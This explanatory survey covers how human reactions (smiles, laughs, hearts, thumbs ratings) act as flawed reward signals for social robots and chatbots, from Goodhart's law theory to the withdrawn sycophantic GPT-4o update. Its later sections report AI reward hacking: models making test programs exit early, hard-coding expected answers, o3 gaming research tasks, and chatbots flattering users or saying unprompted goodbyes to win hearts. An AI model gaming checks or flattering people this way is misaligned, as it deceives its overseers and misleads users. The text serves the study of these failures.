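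Electrodes can detect movements too slight to show on camera. But *Multivariate Timing and Granger Causality Analysis of Spontaneous Facial Mimicry* (Hsu, Kelbakh and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect with video and automatic face-reading software, which a robot could also use. In the study, 26 adults watched live expressions by Nikola, an android with a child's face. The corners of their mouths began to follow Nikola's smile after about 0.4 seconds.

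People's tendency to smile back at a robot is a serious problem for learning, because a robot with a movable face can smile at any time. Suppose a joke gets a reward of 0.40 without a smile from the robot and 0.55 with one. The robot will learn to smile during every joke, and perhaps during sad conversations too if people keep smiling back. Robots whose faces can't move will also be at an unfair disadvantage in comparisons.

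People do not copy every smile, however. In *Behind the Robot's Smiles and Frowns* (Hofree, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2018), 27 students played 32 dice games with the Einstein android as either a teammate or an opponent. The android smiled when it won and frowned when it lost, so when it was an opponent, its smile meant that the student had lost. Students smiled more when they won, whether they learned the result from a smile or a frown. Since the games were pure chance, the students' smiles did not measure how well the android behaved.

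Mimicry is also not a reliable sign that people like a robot. In *Does the Goal Matter?*, Perugia, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2021) asked 45 people to identify emotions shown by a physical robot, a video of a robot, a virtual character and a person on video. The artificial character that participants found most likeable was the one they copied least. Participants also copied expressions more when they were less sure which emotion they saw, so the task of identifying emotions may have changed how mimicry worked.

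Odd expressions can also draw a reaction. In *Associations of Gaze and Facial Behaviors with Subjective Perceptions of Facial Expressions* (Fujii, Wu and Minato, 2026), 14 adults talked freely with Nikola and then reviewed its expressions on video. People had moved their mouths more after expressions they judged strange in context. Those movements were not necessarily smiles, but a reward based on people's overall expressiveness would favour a robot that makes strange faces.

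### Choosing a flattering test

Researchers who compare robots by people's reactions can exploit all these effects without changing a robot's behaviour. They can recruit people who have never met a robot, choose a cheerful game, or let friends compete in the same room. Kingsford warned that they may do this unconsciously. For example, a team might try several activities, drop the ones that seem to bore people, and believe it has only improved the experiment.

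Reporting only a robot's best scenario can inflate its score, even if the scenarios differ only by chance. Suppose a team tests a robot in five scenarios, and its average scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of the five will typically be about 0.12 above the robot's true average. In Kingsford's YouTube test, clips that people labelled strongly positive scored only 0.07 higher on average than slightly positive ones, which is a smaller difference.

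Kingsford's remedy is a standard set of social experiments, like the tests psychologists use to reproduce one another's work. Each laboratory would run the same scenarios and score them with the Social Reward Function. This would limit the choice of scenario, but laboratories would also need common rules for recruiting, briefing and excluding participants.

### Which controls remove which cause

Researchers can match the setting, repeat the sessions, or compare each person's reactions with that person's baseline, but each of these controls accounts for only some of the causes.

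| Cause | Matched settings | Repeated sessions | Personal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cute or touchable body | Only if the bodies match too | Unknown | No |
| Novelty | Only if people are equally used to each robot | Yes, once reactions level off | Partly, if updated often |
| Knowing about the camera | For comparisons, if everyone knows the same | Possibly | Partly |
| Returned smiles | Only if the robots smile equally often | Unknown | No |
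| Flattering scenario | Yes, for comparisons | No | No |
| Unusually expressive participants | Only with random assignment or the same people | No | Mostly |

In the dice game, Hofree and colleagues used each student's muscle activity during the two seconds before the result as a baseline. A robot could similarly compare a person's smile after a joke with their smile just before it. Suppose one person's smile reading rises from 0.40 to 0.60 after a joke, and another's rises from 0.05 to 0.35. The second person reacted more strongly, with a rise of 0.30 compared with 0.20, even though the first person's final reading is higher.

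This baseline can't remove returned smiles, because people return a smile only after the robot has smiled. A designer could have the robot smile at random moments, measure how much people smile back, and subtract that amount. But the dice game suggests that the right amount to subtract would change with the situation.

When the same people meet both robots, differences between participants don't skew the comparison, but the order of the meetings can, as it did in the cuteness study. Researchers can have half the participants meet one robot first and half meet the other first, as Weber and colleagues did with the joke robot, but they should also report the first encounters separately.

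Matched settings are less useful when a robot is learning in one home, because there is no second robot to match. The designer can instead have the robot keep trying its actions in random order, so that novelty and changes in mood affect all of them about equally. The calm greeting would then not lose merely because the robot tried it in the third week. But the robot could still learn to smile just to get smiles back, because smiling itself draws them.

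## How optimisation exploits an imperfect proxy

A robot that smiles only to get smiles back raises its score without doing anything its designers wanted. The same problem affects scores that stand in for smooth traffic, healthy blood sugar or a well-written answer, and computer scientists have developed a general theory of it. In principle, a policy can exploit almost any imperfect proxy. The harm depends on what kind of errors the proxy makes and how strongly training optimises the proxy.

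### Hackable and unhackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call a proxy *hackable* if some change of policy, from π to π′, raises the proxy return and lowers the return on the intended objective:

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Here J is the average return that a policy earns. If no change of policy has this effect, the proxy is *unhackable*.

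Take an invented companion robot with three possible policies:

| Policy | Smile score | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet help | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Joking | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Startling | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Switching from quiet help to joking raises both the smile score and satisfaction. Switching from joking to startling raises the smile score but lowers satisfaction, which is enough to make the proxy hackable. If the robot could not startle anyone, the smile score would be unhackable, even though it badly undervalues quiet help.

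Suppose engineers improve the recogniser until startling scores 0. Smiles and satisfaction then put the three policies in the same order, with startling at the bottom and joking at the top. But the robot can mix its policies. If it tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to spend the day joking or startling, it averages 0.25 for smiles and 0.45 for satisfaction. This mix scores higher on smiles than quiet help does but leaves the person less satisfied, so the proxy is hackable again.

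To rule out every such mixture, quiet help would need a smile score of about 0.43. Its satisfaction lies six-sevenths of the way from startling to joking, so its smile score must lie there too. The proxy therefore has to get the distances between policies right as well as their order.

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this for the set of all *stochastic* policies, those that may choose their actions at random. Over this set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the intended objective does, or if either the proxy or the objective is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. A trivial proxy can't teach a robot anything, so a useful unhackable proxy can differ from the intended objective only in scale.

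The proof relies on the fact that a return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Mixing two policies therefore mixes their returns in the same proportions, and any mismatch in the distances makes a harmful mixture possible. The problem remains if we ignore low-scoring policies or consider only policies that nearly always choose the same action. The proof requires only that a policy's probabilities can change slightly in every direction, which remains possible under both restrictions.

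Useful unhackable proxies exist when a robot has a fixed list of policies and can't mix them. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Leaving things out is safe here only if all the omitted things together matter less than any single thing the proxy includes.

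The theorem shows that training could exploit a proxy, but not that it will. A proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite order, whether or not any training procedure would ever find that pair. Skalse and colleagues accept that this definition is arguably too strict. They still conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable, and advise developers to check a policy trained on one before using it.

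### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version of *Goodhart's law* is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest score partly selects for noise that raised the score. If a robot tries fifty jokes and keeps the one that drew the broadest smile, that joke is probably fairly good, but the robot probably also told it in good light to someone in a good mood, so it will usually do worse next time.

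In *extremal* Goodhart, the proxy correlates with the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. People who laugh more during an evening with friends have usually enjoyed it more. That pattern is weak evidence of how much someone enjoys an evening in which a robot keeps them laughing for three hours without a break.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy is correlated with the goal but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. For example, satisfied people smile, but a robot can also get people to smile by smiling at them first, which does not make them more satisfied.

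*Adversarial* Goodhart requires someone else with their own goal. For example, a firm that supplies the robot's jokes and earns a fee per laugh could add recorded laughter to them. The robot's microphone would pick up the recording, and the robot would count it as the listener's laughter.

Designers who know how noisy the proxy is can partly correct for regressional Goodhart by expecting less from a high score. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 paper on the theory of reasoning agents, describes this variant as apparently the easiest to beat. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply once optimisation leaves the familiar range.

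### What a correlation of 0.49 buys

Kingsford's score had a correlation of 0.491 with human judgements of short video clips. How much would a robot gain by optimising a proxy with that correlation?

The friendliest assumption is that score and satisfaction are *jointly normal*. Each follows a bell curve, and average satisfaction rises in a straight line with the score. Measured in standard deviations from the average, the expected satisfaction is then

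expected satisfaction = 0.491 × score

Suppose a robot picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 possible actions. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the person's satisfaction will average only 0.491 × 3.24 = 1.59 standard deviations above its own mean.

| Options to choose from | Score of the winner | Satisfaction with the winner |
|---|---|---|
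| 10 | 1.54 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.23 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.59 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.39 |

Choosing the highest-scoring option still benefits the person. A robot choosing at random would average 0, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 options satisfies the person less than an average option only about 4% of the time. But a designer who assumed the score was accurate would expect twice the benefit, and the shortfall grows as the robot searches through more options.

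Under this assumption, more optimisation always helps, though more and more slowly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the same result for a goal and an independent error that both follow bell curves. If satisfaction starts to fall while the score keeps rising, this kind of noise can't be the only cause.

There are good reasons to doubt the assumption. Kingsford's human raters used a five-point scale, so their ratings can't follow a bell curve, and they rated how desirable a scene was, not how satisfied anyone in it felt. The two most serious problems, however, are occasional enormous errors and behaviour that the clips did not include.

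### When errors are occasionally enormous

Large values are very rare in a bell curve. They are much less rare in a *heavy-tailed* distribution, because their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth is an example. If two strangers have a billion pounds between them, one almost certainly has nearly all of it.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models a proxy as the true value plus an independent error. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a much lighter one, the average true value falls back to where it began as the proxy's score becomes very high. This happens because nearly every extreme score comes from an extreme error rather than a high true value.

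Suppose, for example, that satisfaction follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the recogniser adds an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. An error above 10 then occurs on average once in a thousand tries, while satisfaction above 10 almost never occurs.

| Options that score above | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.3 |
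| 100 | 0.03 |

Choosing moderately high scores clearly benefits the person, but choosing extreme ones leaves them about as satisfied as if the robot had chosen at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call it a *weak* Goodhart's law when pushing the measure further is useless, and a *strong* one when it is harmful. They proved that which of the two applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal.

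Keeping the trained policy close to the original does not necessarily prevent it from exploiting errors in the reward function. Kwa and colleagues proved that when those errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an enormous average reward by very rarely producing an extreme output and otherwise behaving almost exactly like the original.

Real reward models may not have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues had two open reward models score tens of thousands of random and computer-written passages, and also searched for passages with unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous.

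The Social Reward Function's formula caps the face and voice reward at any moment, so no single reading can be extreme. Totals, such as the number of laughs in a day or the minutes a person spends with a robot, have no such cap. They could include a few huge values, which would make a reward based on them easier for optimisation to exploit.

Optimisation can fail even when errors are light-tailed, if their size depends on the situation. Kwa and colleagues discuss a proxy that makes large errors only when the true value is close to average. Suppose a recogniser is accurate for very happy and very unhappy people but erratic for everyone in between. The very highest scores then come almost entirely from the middle group, so selecting for those scores can't raise average satisfaction above the top of that group's range. Kingsford's function also made its largest errors on neutral scenes, though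 most of the errors Kingsford examined lowered the score.

### Behaviour that nobody measured

A correlation describes only the behaviour it was measured on. Kingsford's was measured on people reacting to one another, so it doesn't show what happens when a machine tries thousands of ways to make someone smile.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this limitation into its definition of reward hacking. It starts from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving, and counts a reward function as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition is more lenient than Skalse and colleagues'. Suppose the base policy is quiet help, with a satisfaction of 0.7. A fall in satisfaction from 0.8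 to 0.75 doesn't count as hacking because it is still above 0.7, but startling people does count.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested five proxies in simulation, all of which correlated with the true reward under the base policy. They then trained policies on each proxy without constraining the optimisation. In the table, higher numbers are always better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

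| Task | What was wrong with the proxy | True reward, base policy | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Measured average speed instead of commuting time | −2.28 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic restrictions | Left out the political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing | Put the cost of insulin before health | −72.6 | −599.0 |
| Chat answers | Used a smaller, less reliable reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 |
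| Watering tomatoes | Gave extra reward for standing in a sprinkler | 5.86 | 2.35 |

In the traffic simulation, the self-driving cars learned to block the slip roads. Motorway traffic then moved freely, which raised the average speed, but the cars on the slip roads waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on a slip road for good, so the correlation between speed and short journeys had never included such a case. The tomato robot stood in a sprinkler, where every plant looked wet to it. A social robot could similarly find an angle or lighting that makes its recogniser classify a neutral face as happy.

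Laidlaw and colleagues also worked out what a correlation does guarantee. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy, they proved that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here r is the correlation, and χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. χ² is the average squared proportional change in how often each situation and action occurs. The amount subtracted grows as the policy moves further from the base policy.

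With a correlation of 0.491, this guarantee covers only a small increase in score. If training shifts a bell curve of scores upwards without changing its shape, the right-hand side falls to zero once the average score has risen by about 0.73 standard deviations. By comparison, the highest-scoring of 1,000 options is 3.24 standard deviations above the average. Satisfaction may well keep improving past 0.73, but the correlation no longer ensures it. The guarantee also doesn't cover anything the base policy never does.

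*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) explains the same problem from the designer's side. When engineers write a reward function, they imagine certain settings and check that it works there, so it is good evidence of what they want only in those settings. For example, an engineer trains a robot to tell grass from dirt and bases its reward on the terrain. If the robot then encounters lava, its terrain recogniser, which was not trained on lava, returns a meaningless answer. The reward function turns that answer into an arbitrary reward, and the robot may drive into the lava.

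A reward model with a tiny average error can fail in the same way. Suppose a robot startles someone in one of 10,000 recorded moments, and the reward model overrates that moment by 0.5. If it scores the others correctly, its average error is 0.00005, which would look excellent in a test. A policy trained on this model can learn to startle people constantly, which makes the error 0.5 at every step.

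*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that, for a given set of situations, a low enough average error in the reward model guarantees low *regret*, the true return that a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. But it also proves that, however low an error threshold designers choose in advance, there are realistic sets of training data for which a reward model can meet the threshold and still lead to a policy with high regret. This can happen because rare situations hardly affect the average error, and training the policy can make them common.

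The error may even be confined to a single state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that must pass through an intermediate state to reach a valuable goal, and then spends a long time back at the start. The proxy is correct except at the intermediate state, where it gives a twentieth of the goal's reward. If the goal is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again, the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays at the intermediate state and never reaches the goal.

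People's reactions make this mistake more likely, because people often smile at a promising start. Someone may smile when a robot gets up to fetch their medicine but barely look up when the robot brings it.

### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also cause harm without any measurement error, by omitting things that matter. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another.

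One of their examples is a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only the first two. The same arithmetic applies to a companion robot whose owner values laughter, conversation, finished chores and reminders to exercise. Suppose the owner's total benefit is the sum of these four amounts, none of them can fall below zero, and limited time keeps the sum of their squares to at most 100.

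Suppose the robot starts with 1 each for laughter and conversation and 7 each for chores and exercise, but its reward counts only laughter and conversation.

| Stage of training | Laughter and conversation | Chores and exercise | Proxy | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Early training helps, because the owner had too little company. After the middle stage, each further laugh does more harm than good, and the owner ends up worse off than at the start. The proxy rises throughout, so anyone who stopped checking after the early improvement would have good reason to trust it.

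Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the machine settles on a final state, it drives every omitted attribute to its lowest possible value. Time spent on chores adds nothing to the machine's reward, so it converts any that remains into laughter. In the table that lowest value is zero. If the omitted attributes can fall much further, for example because a person can become seriously ill, the total loss can be arbitrarily large. This requires that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the person's total benefit stays above a fixed level, so gains in one attribute can't make up for unlimited losses in another.

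The model assumes that the designers never change the proxy and that the machine optimises it completely. In practice, training stops before that point, and designers can change the proxy. The model is most relevant to a system that keeps learning in someone's home for years with the same reward function.

### Over-optimisation curves

When optimising against a proxy first helps and then harms, true reward rises and then falls as optimisation increases. Gao and colleagues measured this curve for reward models that score text. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion *parameters* (adjustable numbers) in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models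 and scored the results with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the system writes n answers and keeps the one that the small model scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the system itself. To measure how far either method had moved from the original system, they used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. It averages the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to give each of its answers, and it is zero if the two behave identically. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

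KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With 1,000 answers, that is 6.91 − 0.999, or about 5.9. Gao and colleagues found that the curves were simplest in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold reward followed one formula for each method, where α and β are positive numbers fitted to the data and log is the natural logarithm:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
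| Distance d at the peak | α / (2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α² / (4β) | β e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at which the gain is gone | α / β | e^(α/β) |

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is α − 2βd for best-of-n and α − β log d − β for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the peak distance, and reinforcement learning at e (about 2.7) times. Beyond that point, the system performs worse than it would with no optimisation.

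With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 and about 1,400 answers. At d = 5 the gain is zero.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so they allowed more optimisation before the decline. Making the policy larger had little effect on where the peak occurred. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so a KL value that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

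The two fitted numbers roughly match two kinds of Goodhart's law. Gao and colleagues link α to regressional Goodhart, which slows the rise, and think that β, which produces the decline, comes mostly from extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are always better within the training data, the reward model learns to favour length and keeps favouring it long after extra length stops helping. Kwa and colleagues similarly suspect that answers with large reward errors also tend to be bad, since independent, light-tailed errors would not produce a decline.

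The experiment leaves out the gap that matters most for reaction-based rewards, between people's reactions and what those reactions are meant to measure. The gold model was correct by definition, so Gao and colleagues measured only how badly the small models imitated it. In a system trained on smiles, even perfect labels would record smiles and not satisfaction. This gap adds to the one they measured, and their curves don't show how large it is.

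### What later work changed

Some training methods learn directly from people's choices between answers and have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that they have the same problem. With GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward, the results showed the same kind of hump, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted it with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

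Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how the hump depends on the amount of data, although more data clearly helped. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

The amount of optimisation the data can support therefore grows only with the logarithm of M. Optimising beyond that amount risks exploiting the reward model's errors, though stopping short of it gives up some of the gain.

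The formula implies steeply diminishing returns from more data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues explain this by comparing training to picking the best of many random draws. With more data, the system can reliably compare more candidates, but the best of a million draws isn't much better than the best of a thousand.

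The test of the rule used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and small reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. Log M explained almost as much, 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the general flattening. The rule also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

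That tolerance is encouraging because reactions are noisy and plentiful, but it applies only to random noise. If people reliably laugh when a robot startles them, a million more laughs will only reinforce the high reward the model assigns to startling people.

### Reward hacking in recent language models

These results show when reward hacking is possible and what form it takes, but not how often it happens in practice. It is common in simulations. In a study cited by Skalse and colleagues, Alexander Pan and colleagues built flawed proxies for nine settings, and training produced reward hacking in five of them. Sometimes the true reward rose with the proxy for a long period, then suddenly collapsed.

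In the strongest language models, the best-documented cases come from programming, where the proxy is a set of automated tests and the intended objective is working software. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that learned during training to make its programs exit before all the tests had run, which the training system counted as a success.

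Developers have reduced the problem. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the report published with those models, describes tests for *hard-coding*, which means writing code that produces the expected answers without solving the task. On average, Opus 4 hard-coded 67% less than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Sonnet 4 hard-coded 69% less.

How often a model hacks its reward depends heavily on the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 did so in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in below 1% of its attempts at a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR attributed much of the difference to the model's ability to read the full scoring code in the research tasks.

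A robot rewarded for smiles can't read its scoring code, but seeing the face that determines its reward is nearly as useful. The face is in front of it for much of the day, so the robot can try one action after another and record which ones produce a smile.

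## Chat systems trained on users' reactions

Chat systems usually can't see their users' faces, but users type replies, tap emojis and press thumbs-up buttons. Developers can count these reactions across millions of messages, which allows far larger experiments than a robotics laboratory can run. They can record a heart emoji, like a key press, without emotion-recognition software, so if training on hearts still goes wrong, better emotion recognition won't fix it.

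### Early chatbots rewarded for users' replies

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on signs of enjoyment in what people typed. They put more than 40 chatbots, built from film dialogue and Reddit conversations, on a website and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and chatbot replies. They then trained new chatbots on these records alone. This let them check the new chatbots before anyone talked to them, but the chatbots got no feedback on new replies during training. A chatbot could therefore overestimate the reward for replies unlike any in the records, and nothing in training would correct the mistake.

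Ninety paid workers talked with the finished chatbots and rated them from 1 to 7 for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness (whether replies fitted what the person had said) and empathy. The table shows the sum of the five ratings, which can range from 5 to 35, for chatbots that each learned from a single reward.

| Reward | What earned it | Total rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Positive emotion in the user's reply | 15.40 |
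| Questions | Question words and question marks in the chatbot's own message | 14.71 |
| Words elicited | A longer reply from the user | 13.70 |
| Improving sentiment | The user's happiest message coming after the unhappiest | 13.60 |
| Conversation length | More turns | 13.57 |
| Manual votes | Users' upvotes and downvotes | 13.00 |
| Laughter | The user typing "ha" | 12.98 |
| Similarity | The chatbot's message being close in meaning to the user's | 12.43 |

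Jaques and colleagues concluded that implicit signals are more scalable than votes for learning what people like, because users rarely vote. The table only partly supports this. Laughter and similarity did worse than votes, and the margins of error, about 1.5 points either way, overlap even for sentiment and votes.

The chatbot trained on laughter became the most cheerful and supportive of the group, but it did not clearly make people laugh more. Its empathy rating of 3.20 was almost the highest, but its relatedness rating of 1.93 was the lowest. People apparently found it kind but thought its replies had little to do with what they had said.

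In a separate comparison, the chatbots learned from a weighted sum of all the rewards except votes. Some were trained without a KL penalty, which discourages drifting away from the original chatbot's language. One of these asked a question in every message and always used the maximum length, producing lines such as "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting." It could earn the question reward whatever the user thought, because that reward depends only on the chatbot's own words. The chatbots with the penalty wrote more plausible sentences and became polite and cheerful. Their total ratings were about 14 to 15, compared with 11 to 12 for those without it.

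Jaques and colleagues found that people reacted more positively to the trained chatbots than to the original ones but did not give them higher quality ratings. This looks like artificial inflation of the reactions, though a study with 718 ratings spread over many chatbots could have missed a small improvement in quality. Jaques and colleagues thought their rewards did not fully cover what makes a good conversation.

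### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta's chat experiment was far larger. Han and colleagues trained a reward model, P[Love], to estimate the probability that a message would receive a heart. They trained it on a million conversations, in which they had raised the share of messages with hearts from about 0.1% to 10%. Given one new message that had received a heart and one that had not, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. But it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users tend not to react well to them.

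Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama chat model. In all three, a helpfulness reward model had a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward model had a weight of 0.3. P[Love] had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one. The researchers randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
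|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Violations in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28% gain means about 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The moderate version's gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 19%.

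Han and colleagues give the helpfulness losses as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness model's zero point is arbitrary. The model was trained on comparisons, which determine only the differences between scores. On the usual scale for such models, a loss of 0.25 means the model predicts that people would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. The true loss could be larger, because every version was also trained to score well on this same helpfulness model.

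### Why the assistant kept saying goodbye

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, since people often end a conversation with a heart. P[Love] learned to predict hearts for farewells, and the chat model then learned to say goodbye to people who were not leaving. In one example, a user greeted the assistant and the high-scoring reply was "It was nice chatting with you." When another user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn.

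This is an example of causal Goodhart. The farewell and the heart occur together because a person's decision to leave leads to both. But someone who wants to continue the conversation has no reason to send a heart after an unprompted farewell.

Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. P[Love] scored one message at a time, so ending the conversation with a farewell did not reduce the chat model's reward, even if continuing would have earned more hearts.

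The farewells probably explain little of the 28% gain. The aggressive version added "bye" to about 2.1% more of its messages than the baseline did. If each of these extra messages earned twice the usual number of hearts, the total would rise by only about 2%. Other sign-offs, such as "take care", may have added a little more.

Most of the gain probably came from a more cheerful tone. The replies became more positive, with more exclamation marks, while their average length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. A warmer assistant may have served some users in those conversations better, but hearts alone can't show that.

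### A reward model that predicted hearts well

Han and colleagues had good evidence that P[Love] worked before they used it for training. They took ten earlier versions of the assistant, none of them directly optimised for hearts, and used P[Love] to score each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that the versions had produced among real users. Even allowing for the small sample, the true correlation is probably above 0.8.

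None of those ten versions had learned to get hearts by saying goodbye, so the correlation measured across them could not show what would happen once training rewarded farewells. The same kind of gap in the data led the self-driving cars to block slip roads.

P[Love] still predicted the direction of change in users' hearts after training. For the moderate version, its average score rose by 18% and hearts rose by 9.7%. For the aggressive version, the score rose by 33% and hearts by 28%. The larger failure was that hearts did not reliably indicate good answers, a relationship the 0.95 correlation did not measure.

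Han and colleagues have some evidence that hearts reflect satisfaction. New users who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Users whose share was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings. But these figures compare different people, so they don't show that getting more hearts from the same person makes that person stay. Someone who already likes the assistant may both send more hearts and come back more often. Han and colleagues also give no retention figures for the three versions they tested on users.

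### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model too *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them excessively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

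The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says user feedback can favour agreeable answers. But this was an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI does not describe a test of the same update without the thumbs reward, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

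OpenAI's automated evaluations before release found no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive response from users. None of the release checks tested for sycophancy.

The trial with users was also poorly suited to finding this problem. OpenAI says it measures thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage in such trials. If training on thumbs ratings makes a model more flattering because people approve of flattery, a trial that counts the same ratings will show an improvement. A trial can reveal this error only if it also measures something that flattery doesn't raise.

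Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a release, even when the user trials looked good. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

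OpenAI did not promise in either statement to stop training on thumbs ratings, which it considers useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the online commentary *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky because people don't understand all the ways it can fail.

### How people rate flattery

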